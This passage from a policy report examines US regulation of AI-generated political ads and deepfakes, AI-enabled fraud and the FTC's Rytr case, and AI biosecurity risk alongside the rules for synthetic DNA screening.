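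Weintraub's provision is one source of the line in which candidates say they approve a message. Candidates must include it if they want discounted airtime and mention an opponent. The provision shows that Cooksey was wrong about the 2002 Act, but it is a weak basis for requiring labels on every political ad that uses AI, including ads by groups that get no discount. *Galliano* is a better argument for the FEC. But the FCC has a long history of regulating political broadcasts and the Postal Service had no comparable history, so a court might have treated the two agencies differently.

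No court had to settle the dispute. The FCC voted 3–2 in July to open the proposal to public comment, which did not make it binding. According to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*, the Republican commissioner Brendan Carr called the plan illegal and said it would "mire voters in confusion". The FCC acknowledged that it had no authority over streaming services, and the proposal did not cover social media either.

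Pillsbury thought this would make the problem worse. Advertisers could avoid the label by moving online, and viewers used to labels on television might assume that an unlabelled online ad contained no AI. The firm also complained that the rule covered any use of AI, even software that adjusted a video's contrast, while most state laws covered only deceptive uses. Pillsbury was not neutral, since its clients would have had to do the labelling, but its objections are serious, partly because viewers learn little from a label that appears on both honest and dishonest ads.

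The FEC had been considering its own rule since Public Citizen petitioned for one in 2023, and Cooksey had cited this in his letter as a reason for the FCC to stay out. In August 2024 he told Axios that the FEC would not propose a rule that year. He said it had limited legal authority and no AI expertise, and should wait for Congress. Weintraub answered that the FEC's authority was "limited, but it's not nonexistent". Instead of proposing a new rule, the commission adopted its interpretive rule in September, which left the bans on fraudulent misrepresentation as narrow as before.

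Within about two months, Cooksey argued that only the FEC could require such disclaimers and that the FEC should not regulate AI in campaign ads. The two positions are compatible, since Congress may have given the power to only one agency and limited it. Together they meant that no federal agency would require a label. Carr became FCC chair in January 2025 and the FEC lost its quorum that spring, so neither agency was likely to return to the subject.

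The FCC and the FEC did fight over jurisdiction, but the fight probably did less damage than the legal gap behind it. If Rosenworcel had won, her proposed rule would still not have covered online ads, and neither agency could have fixed that without Congress.

### The Talarico ads

Campaigns used AI much more in 2026. They and their allies had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated ads by mid-October (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). The great majority came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Some candidates in very small races did the same. In a 2025 school board election near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed candidates who went on to lose published AI clips of their three opponents saying outrageous things, as a reporter recalled in The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence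 political ads is upon us*.

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. PolitiFact found that a pro-Trump group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads about him over several days in June. One showed a lifelike Talarico as a dishevelled street preacher calling Jesus a radical feminist, and another showed him singing in a dress.

No public body clearly had the power to act. The ads were not telephone calls, so the FCC's robocall laws did not apply. The FEC's bans on fraudulent misrepresentation do not cover an independent group that ridicules a candidate without raising money in his name. No federal rule required a label. Some campaigns added one voluntarily, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), and Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won back Congress.

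Texas has a law against deceptive election deepfakes, but the progressive news site Common Dreams pointed out that it covers only state races, and only in the last 30 days before a vote. A U.S. Senate race in June met neither condition. State legislators had proposed dropping the 30-day limit and requiring labels on paid political content made with AI. The proposals had some support from both parties but did not pass.

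Whether anyone should have been able to stop these ads is a separate question. Common Dreams thought one of them was unlikely to fool most voters, and politicians have always had to put up with ridicule. An ad Senate Republicans released in March was more troubling. Sandra Cai, who founded a company that detects deepfakes, thought ads like it were realistic enough to influence even savvy viewers. Her company benefits from such worries, but the March ad was more likely to deceive people than the other one, and a workable law would have to take that difference into account.

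### State laws in court

PolitiFact reported in December 2024 that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections as that year's vote approached, and that many of them required disclaimers on synthetic media published shortly before an election. States that went much further than Texas have had trouble defending their laws in court.

California's main law let people sue over materially deceptive content about candidates during the 120 days before an election. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of it as a threat to free speech. In August 2025 he struck down that law and a second one, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He struck down the second law because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A federal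 court has also blocked Hawaii's law.

These rulings make it difficult for a state to take responsibility for political deepfakes in general. A narrow law like Texas's is easier to defend but misses most of the ads, while courts may strike down a broad one. States probably have the best chance with laws against lies about when, where or how to vote, because they can show a concrete injury to voters without asking a judge to decide whether an insult was fair. Such a law would have covered Kramer's call but not the Talarico ads.

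### Fewer warnings about foreign influence

A foreign government is unlikely to pay a fine or appear in an American court, so federal agencies have mainly tried to spot foreign influence operations and warn people about them. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, several agencies set up units to do this. The Trump administration closed or shrank most of them in 2025. The attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. CISA stopped funding a network that election offices used to share information about threats. The State Department closed its office on foreign disinformation in April, and in August the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the centre that had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. Administration officials said that some of these bodies had started policing what Americans say.

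The Election Assistance Commission, which sets voluntary standards for voting machines, gave election officials an AI toolkit before the 2024 vote. On July 10, 2026, four months before the midterms, the White House fired its two Democratic commissioners, and the remaining Republican reportedly resigned. The Justice Department also wrote to all 50 states that month, threatening to prosecute officials who knowingly kept non-citizens on the voter rolls. Several secretaries of state, who run elections in most states, said in interviews for *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) that the federal government was their greatest threat, ahead of AI or any foreign country. The two quoted at length, from Oregon and Arizona, are Democrats, and one was running for re-election, but they described what they had lost in more specific terms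 than campaign complaints usually do.

Iranian hackers defaced Arizona's portal for candidates in 2025. Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state, responded by having his office help counties with election security and exchange information with state police, intelligence agencies and other states. He called the result a "loose and often informal network", far less robust than one run by a responsible federal agency. His office had no formal relationship with CISA. In Oregon, secretary of state Tobias Read said that CISA and other federal agencies had largely stopped sending experts and sharing intelligence.

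Other reports in the weeks before the vote also described these problems. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that people in state government and industry saw federal cooperation weakening. According to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), CNN spoke to nearly a dozen election security experts and concluded that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. American intelligence officials were still tracking Russia, China and Iran, but cuts had made it harder for them to share their findings with election officials.

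AI companies did some of this work instead. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some of the outlets had published them. A company can close an account much faster than an agency can get a court order, but it sees only the activity on its own service, and it decides for itself what to look for and what to make public. In *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, the voting-rights expert Derek Tisler (2026) relied on reports from technology firms and independent monitors to describe how foreign governments were changing their tactics.

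There is little public evidence of a large foreign AI operation against the midterms. The Iranian stories were scattered across the world. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites sources who said Russia was the most aggressive of the three countries in its online campaigns around the vote. In mid-October, however, it was unclear whether any of them was directing its AI-planned propaganda campaigns at the election. This is mildly reassuring, but less so because the government had just closed several of the offices responsible for looking for such operations.

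The companies' own safeguards were uneven. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. In October, senior Democrats in Congress asked social media companies and AI developers to do more against false voting information and deceptive AI content, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*. No federal agency had the power to make the companies comply. By election day the leading AI developers had set up "war rooms" for the vote, as social media companies had long done,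 according to Newton (2026) in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*.

### After the vote

Talarico won his Senate race. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) concluded that the ads did not sway voters in a year when Republicans lost races up and down the ballot. One candidate's victory is weak evidence for this, because nobody knows how he would have done without the deepfakes, and a bad year for Republicans could have hidden a small effect. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that AI ads decided the election. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

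Some of the possible damage would not appear in the results of a single election. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Nate Persily said he worried less about voters believing a fake than about politicians dismissing real footage as one. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor added that an ad can leave viewers with bad feelings about a candidate even when they know it is synthetic. A disclosure label would do little about either problem, because the viewers O'Connor describes already know the ad is synthetic, and a missing label does not prove that a recording is genuine.

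Election officials may be better placed to help, since they can quickly tell voters whether a rumour about voting is true. But researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the midterms heard that these officials lacked the money and expertise to respond to AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported a growing need for election offices, AI companies and civil society groups to coordinate more closely. CISA and the Election Assistance Commission used to provide some of that help, and no other federal body has taken over.

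## 2024 to 2026: AI fraud, 13 federal agencies and no common strategy

Most people who clone a voice to deceive someone want money. GAO's audit *Consumer Protection* (2025) found 13 federal agencies working to counter scams. None knew of a government-wide strategy, and they had no shared definition of a scam.

### Who can reach each part of a scam

Suppose a retired man gets a call in his granddaughter's voice. The caller says she has crashed a car and needs $15,000 for bail, and he sends it by bank transfer. The caller had found him and a video of his granddaughter on social media, copied her voice with a commercial cloning tool, and paid someone to move the money through several accounts into cryptocurrency. Different public bodies have power over each of the people and companies involved.

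| Part of the scam | Who can act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Justice Department, FTC, FCC (for the call) | The caller is often abroad |
| Voice-cloning company | FTC, state attorneys general | They must show that the company itself broke the law |
| Social media platform | FTC, Justice Department | Section 230 blocks most civil suits over what users post |
| Bank | Bank regulators, CFPB | The customer approved the payment |
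| Money launderer | Justice Department, Treasury Department | The money may be gone before the victim complains |

Under the federal wire fraud law, prosecutors must prove that the caller set out to defraud the victim and used an interstate or foreign call or message to do it. They don't have to prove that the victim paid. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank.

But prosecutors need someone to arrest, and the criminals may be abroad. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), cryptocurrency investment fraud was the costliest fraud of that year, at $7.2 billion, and organised criminals in Southeast Asia ran most of it, using trafficked people as forced labour. A quick complaint may help the victim more than a prosecution, because the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) can alert banks to a fraudulent transfer, and the banks can sometimes freeze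 the money.

The FTC has the most experience with consumer fraud, but the exemptions for banks and carriers prevent it from suing the bank that held the launderer's account or the telephone company that carried the call. Other agencies can, and in December 2024 the CFPB sued the operator of the payment network Zelle and three large banks for failing to protect customers from fraud. It dropped the case the following March, as the new administration was starting to shrink the agency.

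### Refunds and the impersonation rule

The FTC also has trouble getting victims' money back. For decades it went straight to federal court and asked the judge to stop a fraud and order refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the FTC had been using allows injunctions but not refunds. The agency can still win refunds by first bringing a case in its own administrative system and then persuading a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, but this takes much longer.

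A court can order refunds directly if the defendant has broken a specific FTC rule. This is one reason the FTC's impersonation rule matters. The rule took effect in April 2024 and bans falsely posing as a government body or a business. Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, says the rule gives the agency a quicker way to seek relief, and Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today* says it also allows civil penalties.

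The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses does not cover a scammer who poses as someone's granddaughter. In early 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and its chair, Lina Khan, cited voice cloning and other AI-driven scams as a reason. The same proposal, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would also have made suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that customers would use their products for impersonation. An earlier draft did not include the condition about knowledge, but the FTC dropped that version after many commenters warned that it would punish companies that did not know what their customers were doing.

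In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the part on suppliers "at this time". It held a hearing on the rest on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. That hearing is the last step listed in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline kept by the advocacy group Truth in Advertising.

Without the extension, the FTC has to use a slower legal process because the caller pretended to be a relative. If he had pretended to be from the man's bank, the FTC could have used the rule to seek refunds and penalties. The FTC could close this gap in the law without Congress, which is unusual.

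### The Rytr case

The FTC's main attempt to hold an AI toolmaker responsible for its customers' deception concerned fake product reviews. On September 25, 2024, the agency announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Most of them accused companies of lying about AI. For example, DoNotPay offered a chatbot to replace lawyers, but the FTC (2024) alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot was as good as a lawyer and had no lawyers of its own.

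The case against Rytr was different because nobody accused the company of lying. It sold an AI writing service with more than 40 templates for texts such as song lyrics and job descriptions. One template, "Testimonial & Review", could turn a product's name or a few keywords into a detailed review. The FTC alleged that the reviews included specific details the user had never supplied, so they would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. It also alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews.

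The FTC charged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, the same argument the agency had made against Devumi, the seller of fake followers. It also charged that selling the template was unfair to consumers. The commissioners approved the case 3–2. Rytr settled, agreeing not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, and the order became final that December. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* that the case was new because it made a company directly liable for what a third party might do, and that the AI was incidental.

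Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, was one of the two commissioners who voted no. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he traced the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that sold falsely labelled "wool" to shops. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the company responsible for supplying the means of the fraud.

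Ferguson wrote that courts had since applied the theory mainly in two situations. In one, the product is deceptive or has no honest use, like the punch boards manufacturers made for illegal lotteries. In the other, a supplier writes false marketing material that somebody else passes on to consumers. He thought Rytr's template fit neither, since an honest customer could use it for a first draft and correct the mistakes. He argued that for a product with both honest and dishonest uses, the FTC must show that the supplier knew or had reason to know that the customer would break the law.

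Ferguson also pointed out that the complaint did not identify a single fake review that anyone had published. He wrote that the majority's reasoning would make the makers of pencils and word processors guilty too, and would let the government ban Microsoft Word because somebody might use it to write a fake review. He saw that reasoning as a threat to free speech and to a young industry. But he supported the AI case against DoNotPay, and wrote that the law should punish people who use AI to "lie, cheat, and steal" exactly as if they had used a quill.

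Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025. In July the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, the first time it had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The five-seat commission then had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

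In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC found that its original complaint against Rytr had not described a violation of Section 5, and that the settlement therefore burdened innovation without protecting anyone. Rytr agreed to set the settlement aside, so no court ruled on either interpretation of Section 5. By one lawyer's count in Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

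### Should a toolmaker answer for its users' fraud?

The consumer group Consumer Reports (2024) wanted the FTC to hold Rytr accountable for harm that the company could have foreseen. One argument for this is that a toolmaker can see when one customer has generated 10,000 reviews, while a shopper can't tell where a fake review came from and the seller who posted it may be hard to find. The toolmaker can also limit how many reviews each customer generates, which costs far less than finding and suing thousands of users.

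The usage figures are the strongest part of the FTC's case. An honest person is unlikely to have 10,000 purchases to review, although a marketing agency might be drafting reviews for many real customers. Ferguson and Meador answered that the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew what its heavy users did with the text, or that any of it had appeared online. They were right about the complaint, but these gaps seem to be a fault in how the FTC prepared this case, since investigators could have searched for the reviews before settling. They do not show that toolmakers should never be liable.

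A knowledge test would probably work reasonably well for voice cloning. The fake Biden recording was a single cheap job, and the company whose software made it had little reason to suspect anything. The case is very different when a company keeps serving a customer after the police have told it about his scams. The 2025 order accepts that the FTC may sue a supplier who "knows, or has reason to know" of the violation, so the agency can still sue the worst toolmakers.

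Under this test, however, a company can protect itself by not looking. "Reason to know" is meant to prevent that, but nobody has yet established how many warning signs an AI company may ignore. Enforcing the abandoned part of the impersonation rule, which used the same words, would have partly answered that question. The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers arose from other harms.

### Complaints that mention AI

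The FBI counted AI complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. The shares and all but one of the averages in this table are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | $20,699 | $39,946 | |
| Losses in investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
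| Average loss in investment scams | $118,500 | $145,097 | |

The average loss is almost twice as high when the victim mentions AI, mostly because a larger share of these complaints involve investment scams, which cost victims far more than other crimes do. Investment scams make up 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If AI complaints had the usual average loss for investment scams and the usual average for everything else, their overall average would be about $33,600, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. Among investment scams, victims who mentioned AI lost about 22% more than the average.

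The calculation is rough because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints. Even the remaining difference may not be an effect of AI, since people who have lost large sums may write longer and more detailed complaints.

Scams that clone a relative's voice, like the one in the example, are among the best known, but victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress scams" in 2025, less than 1% of all reported losses to AI scams. Businesses lost $30 million to AI scams in which criminals posed as executives or suppliers. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

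All of these figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. A man who has spent months exchanging messages with a fake investment adviser cannot know whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, and the more convincing the chatbot, the less likely he is to mention AI. Many victims don't realise they are being scammed. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency fraud, and 78% of them had been unaware of it, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Most fraud victims never complain to the authorities.

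SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, therefore calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is probably far too low, but it isn't strictly a floor because it may include scams that used no AI. For example, a victim of a scheme that advertised an AI trading robot would mention AI even if the robot never existed. The FBI overstates its case when it argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't notice the AI, since some of those scams presumably didn't use any. Nobody knows the true share, and nobody can say how fast the figure is growing because the FBI did not collect it before 2025.

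### Sixteen recommendations, all open

GAO found that the government could not even count scams in general. Its auditors interviewed officials at the 13 agencies, spoke to industry and consumer groups, and studied agencies' documents and complaint data. Eight of the agencies take complaints from the public, and three of them (the FBI, the FTC and the CFPB) publish annual reports on those complaints.

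The three agencies' numbers are very hard to combine. The FBI estimated that it received about 589,000 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion. It made the estimate only because GAO asked. Its complaint form has no box for scams, so analysts have to work out the type of crime from each victim's account. The CFPB counted 3,210 complaints that might involve scams on payment apps, and had no figure for losses. The FTC put consumer fraud losses for the same year at up to $158.3 billion, 15 times the FBI's figure, after adjusting for victims who never report.

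The agencies cooperate in some areas. For example, the FTC runs a database of consumer complaints that police forces can search, and 46 organisations, including the FBI, contribute to it. But GAO concluded that each agency largely worked on its own. In April 2025 GAO made 16 recommendations, six to the FBI and five each to the FTC and the CFPB. All 16 were still open by July 2026. The replies in this table come from GAO's record of its follow-up.

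| What GAO asked for | FBI | FTC | CFPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government-wide strategy | Agreed to lead it, then paused | Not asked to lead | Not asked to lead |
| Matching complaint data | In favour, but waiting for a bill in Congress | Difficult, but will explore it | Watching the others |
| Each agency's own count of scams | Now reports on "cyber-enabled fraud", a different category | Will review its categories | Watching the others |
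| One national estimate | Disagreed, and suggested the FTC | Already publishes an estimate of fraud | Watching the others |
| A common definition | Disagreed, and is waiting for a bill | Objects to the definition GAO suggested | Needs agreed definitions before it can act |
| Tests of whether anti-scam training works | Disagreed, and sees no way to measure it | Has begun surveying participants | Watching the others |

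The CFPB is waiting for the FBI and the FTC, while the FBI is waiting for Congress and thinks the FTC should produce the national estimate. Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons predicts something close to this.

Some of the objections are reasonable. The Federal Reserve defines a scam as the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain, and GAO suggested that the other agencies adopt this definition or agree on another. The FTC replied that the wording did not match its statute, which covers a much wider range of conduct. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that none of the three agencies had been part of the group that wrote the definition. The FBI also noted that it has no authority to make other agencies accept a definition, which would be a problem for any lead agency.

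In March 2026 GAO's director of forensic audits, Seto Bagdoyan, told Congress in testimony also called *Consumer Protection* (2026) that the three agencies had described plans but given no start dates. According to the testimony, FTC officials thought a single strategy could help, because no agency has the jurisdiction to tackle every kind of scam, but only with significant resources. Treasury officials warned that a fully coordinated strategy for law enforcement might be hard to carry out because so many agencies have overlapping mandates.

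### The White House chooses a different lead

GAO had wanted the FBI to lead because the bureau had relevant expertise and was already writing a strategy on cyber-enabled fraud, but the White House chose another body. On March 6, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*. It gave five departments 120 days to write an action plan against the foreign criminal organisations behind scam centres and cybercrime. The plan had to create a unit inside the National Coordination Center to coordinate federal efforts. Trump had set up the center under an immigration order in January 2025. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Combats Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes*, called it the "lead national element".

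In June 2026 the FBI told GAO that it was taking part in the center and had paused work on GAO's strategy in order to respond to the president's order. GAO answered that the order did not remove the need for a strategy on scams.

The order differs in scope from GAO's recommendation. It targets foreign criminals and calls for prosecutions, sanctions and pressure on the governments that tolerate them. It also calls on the attorney general to recommend a way to return seized money to victims. But it does not mention the FTC or the CFPB, which GAO wanted to work with the FBI on definitions and data. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor pointed out that it also places no direct duties on banks or other companies. The new unit would have no obvious role if the caller in the example were a student in Ohio.

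Trump went further on August 12 with a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). He directed the center to set up a programme in which private American companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups to spy on them or disrupt their operations. A company that did this on its own would normally commit a crime under the CFAA. In the programme, companies act on behalf of the government, and two directors, from the Justice Department and Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing.

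The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it. The departments can require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

Disrupting foreign scam centres makes sense because much of the money goes to them and American prosecutors can rarely arrest the people in charge. But it could turn a fraud case into a dispute between states if officials wrongly assume that a criminal group is independent of any government. They are to assume this unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, although foreign regimes often support such groups, according to the March order. The directors' first report on the programme is due in February 2027.

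Large companies had asked for more federal action. In late 2025 Amazon, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Meta and dozens of others wrote to Congress that scams were a "fast-evolving national security threat", according to The Cipher Brief's *New Presidential Executive Order Targets Transnational Cybercrime*. The companies have good reason to describe scams this way, since criminals do rob their customers, but the description also draws attention to foreign gangs and away from what banks and platforms could do to stop payments and remove fraudulent advertisements.

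### Australia and Britain

Australia opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 inside its consumer and competition regulator. The centre brings together government, police, industry and consumer groups to share data on scams and disrupt them. The Australian government credits it with a 13.1% fall in reported losses from 2022 to 2023, a figure Bagdoyan cited to Congress. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a fifth over the same period.

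The comparison is encouraging, but it cannot show how much of the fall was due to the centre, which existed for only half of 2023. The government was also judging its own programme, and reported losses can fall because fewer people report them. In 2025 Australia passed a law allowing it to impose anti-scam duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, with large fines for breaches.

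Britain's Online Crime Centre is meant to get police, banks, telephone companies and technology firms to work together, but it is probably too new to have affected the fraud figures. Britain has done more about the bank's part in a scam. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most customers whom a scammer tricks into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. If the man in the example had lived in Leeds and sent the money to a British account, he would probably have got most of it back, even if nobody found the caller.

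## 2023 to 2026: biosecurity misuse and the rules for ordering synthetic DNA

Officials who deal with biological weapons have to guess how much AI adds to the danger, because they have very few cases to study. Fraud investigators, by comparison, can learn from a million complaints a year. The officials also have to act before there is a victim, since one successful biological attack could do more damage than all of those frauds together.

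An attacker would probably need information, materials and a place to work, so several public bodies have a chance to stop the attack. The last column gives the most important failure at each stage.

| Stage | Public bodies | What they can do | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an AI model for help | CAISI, Energy Department | Test models if the developer agrees | Legal gap |
| Buying synthetic DNA | White House science office, Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Set terms for buyers with federal funding | Legal gap for all other buyers |
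| Possessing a dangerous agent | HHS, Agriculture Department | Regulate laboratories that hold listed agents | Legal gap for unlisted agents |
| Exporting equipment | Commerce Department | Require licences for some machines and software | Unused law |
| Investigation | FBI | Investigate suspicious orders and possible crimes | Capacity |

### How much does AI help?

Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Plans from the internet-only group scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for the group that also had the model. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a serious risk, and released the model with stricter protections than it had used before.

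Sceptics reply that the hard part of turning a plan into a weapon is practical skill, which people learn slowly in the laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in the summer of 2025 by randomly assigning 153 novices to work through a set of laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so AI gave no measurable advantage on the trial's main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

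The second trial is better evidence about real attackers because it measured what people did rather than what they wrote. But so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both trials also used models from 2025, and today's are much stronger.

Neither trial tested whether specialised biological design tools could help experts to make something new. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this mainly as a danger from future tools. Forecasts differ widely, and War on the Rocks, a national security publication, contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI might give step-by-step instructions for designing lethal pathogens within two to three years. In March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science,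 suggested that the tools of the time were too limited to design a pandemic pathogen in the near term.

Congress does not have to settle this argument before it regulates DNA orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns for compulsory screening, writes in its *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026) that about 100,000 people worldwide can already engineer a pandemic virus. Nobody can check that figure closely. But even if the true number is a tenth as large and AI adds nothing to it, checking who buys the materials would be worthwhile, and it would be more valuable if AI does increase the number.

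### Testing the model

Biden's 2023 order directed the Energy Department to develop tests for weapons risks, and CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. No federal statute requires developers to accept testing or lets the department or CAISI block a model's release because of the results.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard biosecurity report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), was still calling in August 2026 for compulsory biosecurity tests before AI models are released, with a body such as CAISI setting the standards. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department evaluate the most powerful models instead. CAISI is small and more staff would help, but they would not give it the power to make testing compulsory.

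### From voluntary checks to a federal framework

Biologists have long ordered custom DNA online, and some laboratories now make it themselves with benchtop machines. A seller can check whether an order matches a known hazard and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The industry began these checks on its own initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists first made a virus by chemical synthesis. Private developers had written screening software by the middle of that decade. The paper describes what companies and government did next as a series of reactive steps.

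HHS has published voluntary guidance for sellers, customers and makers of benchtop machines. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says the guidance recommends that sellers verify who will receive a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most large companies seem to take this seriously, but according to ARI, testers found several American companies willing to ship fragments of listed dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking the buyer any questions. A careful company also pays for checks that its less careful competitors skip.

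Biden's 2023 order called for firmer rules, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a screening framework on April 29, 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone who took federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines for making it from suppliers that followed the framework. Its weak point was verification, because suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

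### The May 2025 order and 15 months of waiting

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which dealt mainly with dangerous research on pathogens. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and 120 days to do the same for a separate policy on risky research. That policy was due to take effect the day after the order was signed, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

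The science office missed both deadlines. The research policy came out in July 2026 and included monitoring for dangers from AI. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some research was too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for reporting on high-risk work (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Scientists had mixed reactions to the policy. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would fund (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

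The replacement for the screening framework did not come out until November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline. In the meantime, laboratories and suppliers had a framework that the president had already marked for replacement. The White House missed the deadline even though it already had the power to issue a replacement without a new law, since it was only changing the terms of its own grants.

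### What the November 2026 policy requires

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening covers DNA and RNA. It is stricter than the 2024 framework, mainly because somebody other than the supplier now does the checking. It divides the work among several bodies, as described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from a company that trains research staff:

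- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, writes the screening standards and verifies the organisations that screen orders.
- HHS, working with the Agriculture Department, publishes a list of approved suppliers.
- Laboratories with federal life sciences funding may buy only from suppliers on the list.
- Suppliers must send orders to a verified screener, check their customers' identities, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

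The penalties fall on the laboratory. A violation can bring an immediate loss of funding and bar the laboratory from new funding for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

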